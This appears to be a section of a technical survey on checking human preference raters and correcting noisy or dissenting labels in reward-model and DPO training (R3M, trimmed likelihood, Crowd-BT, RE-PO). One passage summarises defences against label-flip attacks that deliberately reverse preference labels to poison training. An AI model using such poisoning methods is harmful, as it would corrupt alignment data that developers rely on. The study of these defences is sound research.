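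The developer should swap the order of the two responses when repeating a pair. Without the swap, a rater who always clicks on the left would agree with themselves perfectly. With it, this rater picks the other response every time and scores 0%, which is easy to tell apart from random choice. A delay also helps, because a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' responses are, uses delayed repeats in reversed order in its human ratings of similarity.

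### How often preference raters agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most relevant recent measurement. Participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own chat histories. In each pair, only one response drew on personal information about the participant. Nobody else could say which response that person ought to prefer, so screening raters by their agreement with others would have made little sense.

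Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall figure happens to equal the one for raters A and C. With only 75 pairs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%, and the rate for slight preferences could be no better than chance. Chance may be below 50% here because participants could answer "about the same", as they did in 18% of the judgments the researchers kept. If a random chooser also gave that answer 18% of the time, and a tie on the second occasion counted as a disagreement, the chance rate would be 41%.

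Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones. They applied the check to a kind of label rather than to individual raters, which was sensible because an average of 7.5 repeats per person is too few to judge a rater fairly.

Xu and colleagues argue that a tie isn't noise, since two responses may be equally good or hard to compare. A rater who sees no difference but has to choose will look inconsistent when the pair is repeated. Allowing ties, and counting two ties as agreement, avoids penalising this rater for seeing no difference.

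The problem seems to go beyond ties. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. They looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In 136 of 683 cases, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt and response were exactly the same. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

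We can't calculate a rate of self-agreement from those 44 cases because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. In the "Hello" example, a person could reasonably have no view on how good the greeting is and still judge medical advice with care. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as answers without any real preference behind them and only four as signs of confusion or inattention, but this sorting rests on their own reading of each case.

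In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. This does not measure self-agreement, because a person who misses a swap might still make the original choice again if they saw both responses. It does show that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check, since the explanations given after unnoticed swaps matched genuine ones in length and timing.

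The second paper, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers in both orders. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that memory of the first comparison couldn't affect the second. When the two choices differed, the students may therefore have had different opinions.

### Whom a self-consistency rule removes

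Removing raters who fail a self-consistency check can change which values the data represent, even though the check doesn't compare them with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

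Consistent raters may be stricter because people who think carefully about harm see more of it. Strict raters may also have had less room to be inconsistent, since a person who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 can't disagree with themselves by much. The study does not settle this, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't predict from such traits whom the filter would remove, even though it would make the remaining judgments stricter.

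The same thing can happen with pairs. Raters with strong preferences pass repeat checks more often than raters with mild ones. Someone who leans 95% to 5% almost always passes, while someone who leans 60% to 40% is hard to tell from someone answering at random. Rater C passes as often as A only because the example gives them equally strong preferences. If a minority in a real pool cared less about a subject than the majority did, screening with repeated pairs on that subject would remove a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

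### Attention checks and gold questions

The third check uses questions with known answers, which developers call gold questions. An attention check is a simple gold question that anyone who is reading should get right. Kraus and Kroll surveyed 86 people about which questions call for a subjective answer, and excluded the six who failed a single control question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments based on attention checks and other signs of trouble, such as incomplete pairs and abnormal behaviour.

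A rater who guesses at random has a 50% chance of passing a single gold question. If the test has eight questions and allows one miss, that rater passes only 3.5% of the time, while a careful rater who gets each question right 95% of the time passes 94% of the time. Eight gold questions separate careless raters from careful ones better than 46 repeated pairs do, because the developer can choose questions on which careful people rarely differ.

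This efficiency depends on where the answer key comes from. Some keys record facts, such as which of two responses gives the right date for a battle, or whether the two responses are identical, as in the catch items in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Raters A and C should do equally well on these items.

Other answer keys test whether raters follow instructions. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the response under 100 words, a rater who picks the longer one has made a mistake, even if they like it better. The same applies when the guidelines tell them to prefer the response that refuses a dangerous request. Here the developer has made a decision about values and is checking that raters follow it. That seems legitimate as long as the developer doesn't later describe the labels as the raters' own preferences.

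Detailed instructions can also produce agreement that means little. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA defined categories of television violence so strictly that their raters agreed closely, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A perfect score against an answer key based on those definitions would show that a rater had followed the rules, but it would be little evidence of how viewers see violence.

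The remaining answer keys record the researchers' own preferences. A researcher decides which of two acceptable responses is better and marks raters by whether they agree. This is an agreement rule that compares raters with a few researchers instead of with other raters, although it looks like a factual test and is also scored as a percentage correct.

### OpenAI's hiring tests for InstructGPT

The best-known example of this mixture dates from 2022. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how OpenAI selected a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates went through four tests:

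| Test | What OpenAI compared or scored | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content | Agreement with the researchers' own flags | 75% |
| Rank several responses to a prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Write responses to sensitive prompts that call for nuance | Researchers' average score, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
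| Say for which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech | The candidate's own statement | none |

The researchers used the cut-offs as a guide but made the final selection by judgment. They used the fourth test to try to broaden the team, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group.

None of the first three tests has a purely factual answer key. Ranking responses by overall quality depends on both factual accuracy and taste. Cultures differ on what counts as sensitive and on what counts as a nuanced response to a sensitive prompt. A candidate could fail by being careless, misreading the instructions, or disagreeing with the researchers.

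Suppose a test with a 75% cut-off contains 40 separate comparisons, 30% of them contested, and the researchers' rankings follow the shared scale. Rater A matches the key 80% of the time on average and passes about 84% of the time. B passes about 0.1% of the time. C matches the key 62% of the time on average and passes about 3% of the time. The test therefore excludes C almost as reliably as it excludes coin flippers. If the researchers had used only uncontested pairs, C would have passed as often as A.

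OpenAI's figures give no sign that the screening tests made raters agree more. The screened contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, recruited without the tests to see whether the model would please people who hadn't helped to train it, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups did different work, so this isn't a clean experiment. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a candidate who scored 75% on the ranking test agreed with the researchers about as well as researchers had agreed among themselves.

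The same 75% cut-off would be far too strict on other data. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preferences about helpful and harmless responses, only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. If a developer used those labels as the answer key, most attentive people would probably fail.

Hiring tests on preferences also exclude people before they label anything, so nobody can check afterwards whether those who failed were careless or held different values. A developer who flags a rater later can at least look at that rater's labels and reconsider. This is possible even when each comparison has only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, to save money.

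### Using the checks on reward-model data

Circular triads transfer worst to preference data, because a triad needs three responses to the same prompt and most datasets have only two. Choices on different prompts can't be combined into a triad, because they have no response in common.

A developer can get triads by generating a third response and showing all three pairs separately. If the three responses are evenly spaced and choices between neighbours split 80% to 20%, a careful rater's choices will be circular 7.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a rater who flips a coin. Distinguishing the two raters with the same error rates as before takes about 29 prompts, or 87 labels. That is more than the 46 extra labels needed for repeated pairs, but all 87 are new comparisons that can go into the training data.

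Ranking several responses at once seems to take less work than comparing them in pairs, but it can't reveal circular preferences. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yielded six to 36 pairs. A rater who shuffles seven responses at random produces 21 labels with no circular triads and a perfect coefficient of consistence. The developer can check for this by asking for the same ranking again. Because the 21 pairs are not independent, repeating a ranking of seven responses gives only about as much evidence against random shuffling as repeating ten separate pairs.

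The same person also needs to judge every pair in a set. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the students judged all 15 pairs from sets of six answers. On average, removing every contradiction would have required changing 2.2 of the 15 judgments for sets whose answers clearly differed in quality and 6.5 for sets of similar answers. But because the judgments came from several people, the contradictions don't show that any one student was inconsistent. Three people with the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y would contradict one another as a group even if each was consistent.

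Developers can use repeated pairs and gold questions with ordinary preference data if they plan for them. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice, so nobody can run the repeat check on them afterward. They suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. Someone who labels thousands of pairs could easily rate 46 repeats over several weeks, but that is far too many for a volunteer who labels 20.

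### Raters who pass without judging well

The table compares the checks on the example raters and on two people with simple habits. We assume that the seven responses are evenly spaced, C reverses all the pairs in a contested set, and 30% of the pairs in the preference key are contested. A careful rater gets 95% of the factual questions right.

| Rater | Circular triads, seven responses | Same choice on swapped repeat | Match with factual key | Match with preference key |
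|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the scale | 0.6 | 68% | 95% | 80% |
| B, flips a coin | 8.75 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C, 30% of pairs contested | 0.6 | 68% | 95% | 62% |
| Always picks the left response | 8.75 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 0 | 100% | depends on the key | depends on the key |

The rater who always picks the longer response has the best results in the first two columns. Lengths form a ranking, so this rater's choices never form a cycle. A developer who kept the most consistent raters would keep this one before A or C.

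The developer also cannot reliably spot a rater who favours longer responses by looking for a length bias in the finished reward model, because noisy labels alone can produce that bias. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed.

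These checks also miss consistent misreadings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". This person will give the same answers on every repeat. Finding the difference requires asking raters how they understand the instructions, or comparing how groups of raters treat particular kinds of item. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot to choose would probably pass too, since chatbots are good at factual questions and can be quite consistent.

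Gold questions can catch a rater who always picks the longer response if the shorter response is correct in every question, because this rater then gets them all wrong. If the longer response is correct in 70% of the questions, the rater gets 70% right and may look only a little careless. The correct answers need to be matters of fact, however. If they only reflect the researchers' preference for short responses, the test would also fail a careful rater who values detail.

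## Treating unexpected labels as rare errors

Sparse-error methods need only the labels a developer already has, whereas repeated pairs and gold questions require extra labels that most existing datasets lack. These methods fit a shared scale and give each label an error term, a number that can account for the difference between the rater's choice and the scale's prediction. A penalty keeps most error terms at zero, and a label with a nonzero term counts as a probable mistake. Because this agreement rule applies to single labels, it can catch a single mistake by a good rater, but it can also flag a minority rater's labels on contested pairs without flagging that rater's other labels.

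### Ranking images from crowdsourced choices

Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels*, used error terms to learn how interesting people find an image. Online workers had seen two images at a time and picked the more interesting one. A linear formula turns an image's features, such as whether it shows an unusual scene, into a score. The model expects the chosen image to score about 1 point higher than the rejected one, and each label adds this amount to the total cost:

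cost of one label = ½ × (1 − gap in scores − error term)² + λ × |error term|

λ sets the penalty for calling a label a mistake. Suppose λ is 1 and a rater chose the image that scores 0.5 lower. The label misses the expected gap by 1.5, and the total loss is lowest with an error term of 0.5, which leaves a miss of 1. Any miss smaller than 1 gets no error term. This penalty on the error term's absolute value is an L1 penalty. The combined loss is equivalent to the standard Huber loss, which squares small misses but grows only linearly for large ones.

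To decide which labels to drop, Fu and colleagues gradually lower λ from a very high value and record the order in which the labels' error terms become nonzero. The earliest labels are the most suspicious. The researchers drop a preset share of the labels in that order and refit the scores.

They compare this with majority voting, which keeps the more popular choice on each pair. Suppose the true order of five images, from least to most interesting, is A, B, C, D, E, and most voters get the four neighbouring pairs right. If two of three voters wrongly prefer A to E, majority voting keeps their choice. The error-term method can detect the mistake because it conflicts with the other four results. This method can also work with only one label per pair.

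With so few labels, detecting errors depends largely on the image features. If every image had its own score, independent of its features, only labels that formed a cycle could contradict one another. Most preference datasets contain no such cycles, so independent scores could fit every label perfectly. A label looks wrong only because responses with similar features fared differently in other comparisons. Fu and colleagues rely on image features to identify similar items, and a reward model relies on what it has learned about text.

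The main test used 2,222 images and 16,000 comparisons. On an average pair, about 80% of the labels favoured the same image. The researchers trained on 1,000 images and ranked the rest, over ten random splits. Dropping 20% of the comparisons gave a ranking closer to the reference than majority voting did, for a wide range of dataset sizes. Majority voting did no better than keeping every label. Accuracy kept improving until they had dropped about 55% of the comparisons.

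The reference ranking came from the earlier study that had collected the comparisons. For a property like interestingness, it can only represent a consensus, so matching it more closely doesn't show that the dropped labels were mistakes. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a question with a right answer, which of two faces was older. They simulated errors based on the mistakes that 20 willing workers made in 4,000 comparisons, then added random labels. The method still worked when 35% of the labels were wrong, and it tended to drop the most obvious errors first.

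Fu and colleagues also imagine raters comparing pictures of Cookie Monster, from *Sesame Street*, and the Monkey King, from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. If most raters grew up with *Sesame Street*, a rater in the minority who knows the novel and prefers the Monkey King is an outlier by their definition. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus score could be meaningless to someone whose taste is completely different.

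### Adding an error term to the Bradley-Terry model

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, brought the idea to reward models with a method called R3M. They add an error term to the margin in the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of the rater's choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−(margin + error term)))

The loss for one label then includes the same kind of L1 penalty:

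loss for one label = log(1 + exp(−(margin + error term))) + λ × |error term|

For a given margin, a short formula gives the best error term:

error term = log(1/λ − 1) − margin, or 0 if that is negative

Training alternates between computing the error terms for a batch of labels and adjusting the reward model in the usual way with those terms held fixed. This adds almost no computation.

The formula limits how much any label can influence the scores. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a label pulls on the gap between two scores with a strength of 1 minus the predicted chance of the rater's choice. A choice that the model gave a 99% chance pulls with a strength of 0.01, and one that it gave a 1% chance pulls with a strength of 0.99. In R3M, whenever the error term is above zero, the margin and the error term add up to log(1/λ − 1). The predicted chance is then exactly 1 − λ, so the pull is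 exactly λ. When the error term is zero, the pull is λ or less. Therefore:

pull of one label = the smaller of λ and (1 − the chance the model gives the rater's choice)

R3M thus downweights the labels it flags. A flagged label still moves the scores toward the rater's choice, but its gradient with respect to the score difference is capped at λ. The value of λ also determines which labels are flagged. At λ = 0.75, R3M flags choices to which the model assigned less than a 25% chance. At λ = 0.2, it flags any choice below 80%, including many to which the model assigned more than a 50% chance.

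### What the cap does to a split population

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer X to Y and 20% prefer Y to X. Let p be the fitted chance of preferring X. Ordinary training settles where the two groups pull equally hard:

0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.2 × p, so p = 0.80

With λ = 0.2, each label for Y pulls with a strength of only 0.2:

0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so p = 0.95

The model now predicts a 95/5 split, and the gap in scores has grown from 1.39 to 2.94. The same calculation gives the fitted preference for other splits:

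| Raters who prefer X | Fitted at λ = 0.75 | Fitted at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 81% |
| 60% | 60% | 87% |
| 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

The effect of the cap depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.75, the cap leaves close splits unchanged and slightly exaggerates lopsided ones. At λ = 0.2, even a 51% majority becomes a fitted preference of 81%, because almost every label on both sides has the same capped influence and the larger group outweighs the smaller. Any λ below 0.5 turns a bare majority into a fitted preference of at least 1 − λ.

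These figures assume that the reward model treats all such pairs alike and fits their overall percentage. They are the same whether raters disagree with one another or each rater is inconsistent.

For raters like C, the cap can be worse than removal. When they make up a fifth of the pool, deleting their labels raises the favoured response's share on contested pairs from 68% to 80%. Keeping the labels with λ = 0.2 gives a fitted preference of 91%, because the cap also weakens the occasional dissent of raters like A. At λ = 0.75, the fitted preference stays at 68%. R3M doesn't use rater identities, so it can't detect that the same people repeatedly dissent on the same subjects.

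### Results on robots and Llama 2

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots, for which a program supplied the true reward. They corrupted the preference labels in three ways, each at three strengths. In the first, simulated raters chose at random more often when two clips were close in quality. In the second, raters gave too much weight to the end of a clip. In the third, the researchers reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in true reward. They scored each robot's performance relative to training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

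R3M had the higher average in 26 of the 27 settings, although the results varied a lot between runs. With a medium amount of random choice, for example, the four-legged Ant robot's score rose from 0.67 to 0.85. Reversing the clearest pairs was the hardest test:

| Labels reversed | Ant, ordinary training | Ant, R3M | HalfCheetah, ordinary training | HalfCheetah, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
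| 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Both methods failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong in this organised way. R3M cannot recover the right answer when most labels on a recognisable set of pairs are wrong.

The researchers chose λ separately for each setting, from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose 0.1 most often, in seven of the 27 settings, and 0.2 only once. At 0.1, an 80/20 split would become 97.5/2.5. These low values harmed no minority here, because each robot had one true reward.

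The researchers could also tune λ against that reward, which a developer working with human preferences doesn't have. Held-out labels are only a partial substitute. On an 80/20 pair, a model that predicts 95/5 has the same accuracy as one that predicts 80/20, because both pick X. Its average loss is higher, 0.64 instead of 0.50, so a developer who checks only accuracy will miss the exaggeration. But the loss would rise equally if the 20% were mistakes in the held-out labels, so the developer can't use it to tell which λ is right.

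For language models, Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A response's score is based on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began, and the margin is the difference between two such scores. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the dialogues in HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the trained model's responses with those the model gave before preference training, on 800 prompts per task.

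On dialogue, R3M won 64.1% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 59.9%. On summaries, R3M won 62.1% and DPO won 57.7%. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the gains are encouraging but not large. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.65 to 0.85, which would barely change an 80/20 split.

R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this to mean that the summary data may contain more errors. The difference could also arise because the model was less confident about dialogues. At these values of λ, R3M flags a label only if the model gave the rater's choice a probability below a cutoff of between 15% and 35%. If the model seldom makes such lopsided predictions, R3M will flag few labels, however many are wrong.

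Claude 3 agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the others, which suggests that R3M found some mistakes. But Claude's disagreement is no better than another rater's for telling a mistake from an unusual taste.

### The condition that errors become rare

Bukharin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the learned scores. Leaving out constants, it is:

(number of wrong labels + number of scores to learn) / number of labels

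For a fixed set of responses, the bound shrinks to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If 10,000 labels include 100 errors and a million labels include 1,000, the share of errors falls from 1% to 0.1% and the condition holds. If a fifth of raters hold a different view, they supply 2,000 of the first 10,000 labels and 200,000 of the million. Their share stays at 20%, so the bound does not approach zero.

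Most careless labeling also violates the condition. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) argue that collecting more preference data doesn't reduce the share of wrong labels. A developer who hires more raters from the same source should expect about the same proportion of careless ones.

The theorem also gives little reason to choose R3M over ordinary training. It sets λ to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, in a formula that averages the losses but sums the penalties, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula for a single label. Since a label's pull is always below 1, the cap never applies and all the error terms stay at zero. The bound therefore describes ordinary Bradley-Terry training with a limit on the size of the scores. It implies that a few wrong labels do little damage in a large dataset, even without correction.

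### Dropping a fixed share of labels

Trimmed maximum likelihood removes the worst-fitting labels entirely. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) assume that at most a share ε of the data is corrupt. They fit the scores, keep the share 1 − ε of labels with the highest likelihood, and refit on those, repeating until the likelihood stops improving much. A removed label can return if a later fit makes it more plausible.

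Unlike Bukharin and colleagues, they allow the corrupt share to stay constant as the data grow. They prove that the trained system's shortfall from the best possible behaviour is nearly proportional to ε when the pairs vary in every relevant way, and proportional to the square root of ε under a weaker assumption. The best behaviour is defined by one true reward, so if the minority's labels count as the corrupt share, the theorem guarantees that the minority will have little influence.

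The developer must supply ε, and so needs to know roughly how much of the preference data is wrong. If 100 labels on a pair split 80/20 in favor of X over Y, dropping the worst-fitting tenth leaves 80 for X and 10 for Y, a fitted preference of 89% for X. Dropping a fifth leaves no labels for Y, and the gap in scores grows until it reaches whatever limit the developer has set. When a dataset mixes close and lopsided pairs, trimming removes the smallest minorities' labels first, because the model gives those labels the lowest probability.

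Mandal and colleagues ran only simulations of movement on a grid and left language models to future work. The closest test on a language model comes from the Llama 2 experiments, where one comparison method was to train a DPO model, drop the pairs whose learned margin was below a threshold, and train again. This method had the best win rate on summaries, 62.6%, but its 55.1% on dialogue was lower than ordinary DPO's. It also required twice as much training as R3M.

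Removing pairs without looking at which response the rater preferred avoids targeting dissenters. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who deliberately reverses labels. They use the difference between the two responses in each pair to calculate how much reversing the label would change training, then drop the K pairs where the change could be largest. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, similarly set each label's weight before seeing the rater's choice.

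Under a rule like this, an 80/20 split among the remaining labels stays 80/20, but the developer loses both majority and minority labels on the pairs that may be the most informative. Yang and colleagues tested their rule on simple models built from text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, using 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured how far each trained model was from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, trimming them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a subtler attack, trimming cut it only from 0.130 to 0.118, and both models in that comparison used an extra penalty to keep them from drifting too far.

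### Reliability weights for single labels

Luo and colleagues replace the error term with a reliability weight between 0 and 1. Training uses the label in full at a weight of 1, ignores it at 0.5, and reverses it at 0. Their penalty grows as the weight falls but levels off at a maximum, so training can reverse a label that conflicts strongly enough with the model's prediction. They argue that methods like R3M give biased results because an L1 penalty never levels off.

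In a simulation where 5% or 10% of labels were wrong, all on pairs with a clear right answer, they compared three approaches:

| Method | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error terms with an L1 penalty | 99% | 34.5% | 19% |
| Trimmed likelihood | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Reliability weights | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |

The L1 method caught nearly every error, but it also flagged a third of the correct labels. The other two methods were far more precise, though the conditions were nearly ideal, with simple scores and obvious errors.

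The flags were much less accurate on a language model. Luo and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-produced preferences, after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Their method flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others, so at best half of its flags were right. They used a setting that reduces the weight of suspicious labels without reversing them, which seems wise given how many flags were wrong.

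The trained models nevertheless did well. A separate reward model compared their responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, the reliability-weighted model won 55.1% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO trained on the same reversed data won 34.5%. But another method, PLC-DPO, won 54.0% even though it spread its corrections evenly over reversed and unreversed labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed. Much of the improvement may come from making training gentler overall, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a method has found the mistakes.

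Errors that follow a pattern are harder still. Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which the wrong labels depended on a feature unrelated to quality, much as raters might favour long answers. Their method reduced the error in the direction of the learned preferences only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on correct labels. They note that a minority of wrong labels that follow a pattern can distort the first fit, which the method needs to judge the labels.

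### Where the assumption holds

A single label gives limited evidence of error, even if the developer knows the true scores. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, the best possible test is wrong at least 20% of the time when careful raters split 80/20. This minimum error rate falls to 1% when they split 99/1. Identifying every reversed label among 20,000 would require score gaps of about 10, at which a careful rater picks the worse response only about once in 20,000 choices.

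Errors are usually less common than that test assumes, which makes an unexpected label on a close pair even weaker evidence of a mistake. Suppose that accidents reverse 5% of labels. On pairs where careful raters split 80/20, reversed labels make up 17% of the choices against the favoured response, and the rest are sincere. On pairs where careful raters split 99/1, reversed labels make up 84% of those choices, so treating an unexpected label as a mistake is usually right.

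The method can work well on such pairs. Suppose careful raters choose the factually correct response 99% of the time, and raters click the wrong button on 2% of labels. The correct response then wins 97% of the time, and ordinary training produces a reward gap of 3.5 instead of 4.6. R3M with λ = 0.3 restores the fitted preference to 99.1% and the gap to 4.7. The same setting would turn an 80/20 disagreement about tone into 92.5/7.5. A developer could apply the cap only to prompts with checkable answers and use ordinary training for the rest. This depends on the developer sorting the prompts correctly and careful raters knowing the right answer.

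## Estimating each rater's reliability

R3M, the error-term method for reward models, limits the influence of a surprising label regardless of who gave it. If a developer knows who gave each label, training can instead learn a reliability number for each rater along with the scores. That number determines whether the rater's labels count in full, count for less, or are reversed. This needs no gold questions or repeated pairs, but it is still an agreement rule, because the number measures how well a rater's choices match a scale fitted to everyone's labels.

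### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model of this kind called Crowd-BT. Each rater has a reliability q, the chance of reporting the true preference rather than its opposite:

chance of choosing X over Y = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

p is the usual Bradley-Terry probability that X beats Y. A rater with q = 1 follows the scale. At q = 0.5, the formula gives 50% for any scores, so the rater's labels don't affect them. At q = 0, each label counts as a vote for the item the rater rejected. Chen and colleagues describe such a rater as malicious or poorly informed, since a person who has misunderstood the criteria may produce the same labels as a saboteur.

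Fitting alternates between finding the best scores for the current reliabilities and finding the best reliabilities for those scores. Chen and colleagues tried this on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 online workers judged which of two texts was harder to read. Each of the 491 texts already had a grade level from 1 to 12. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of text pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The gain is small, perhaps because most workers were good at the task, with Crowd-BT rating about half of them as perfect.

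### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same formula to language models. They use expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting the model to the estimate. The hidden fact here is whether each label is correct. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability p, then:

confidence in the label = q × p / (q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p))

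Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.7 and chooses a response that the model gives a 20% chance of being the better one. The confidence that the label is correct is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%. RE-PO then trains on the label with a weight of 0.37 and on the opposite label with a weight of 0.63. The rater's new reliability is the average confidence in all their labels, which RE-PO tracks with a running average over batches.

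A label trained 63% as its opposite still moves the scores slightly towards the rater's choice. Its pull on the gap in scores is the confidence in the label minus the probability the model gives the rater's choice, or 0.37 − 0.20 = 0.17, compared with 0.80 in ordinary training. A label pushes the scores away from the rater's choice only when the rater's reliability is below 0.5. The pull shrinks as a label becomes more surprising. If the model gave the same rater's choice a 1% chance, the pull would be about 0.01, whereas R3M would still apply its full cap.

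Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers each rater's true reliability if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly. That assumes much of what a developer wants to learn. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to assign high confidence to wrong labels, and they start from models that companies had already trained to follow instructions. A rater's estimated reliability therefore depends partly on how much the rater agrees with the starting model's preferences.

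### What RE-PO improved

The main experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which the researchers trained on preferences between responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. They added RE-PO to DPO and to three related methods, IPO, SimPO and CPO. They also tried label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with a reference response, after a correction for length:

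| Method | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, ordinary | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat ordinary training in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points, but label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. With DPO, RE-PO also beat two methods designed for noisy labels, rDPO and Hölder-DPO, on both models. The 7.0-point gain depended on a starting reliability of 0.9. At 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the same model gained only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

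These results provide little evidence about individual raters, because the data had no rater identities and the researchers treated every label as coming from one "virtual annotator". With a single shared reliability, RE-PO can't separate a careless rater from a careful one, but it can still exaggerate majorities. If the reliability settles at 0.9, an 80/20 split becomes 87.5/12.5, because the model counts some of the dissent as error.

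The test with real, identified raters used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. Compared with ordinary DPO, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were similar with a different AI judge. Most raters had an estimated reliability close to 1, and a smaller group scored much lower. A low score reflects disagreement with the model's developing preferences, which could come from carelessness or from unusual tastes, though Cao and colleagues describe the low scorers as noisy.

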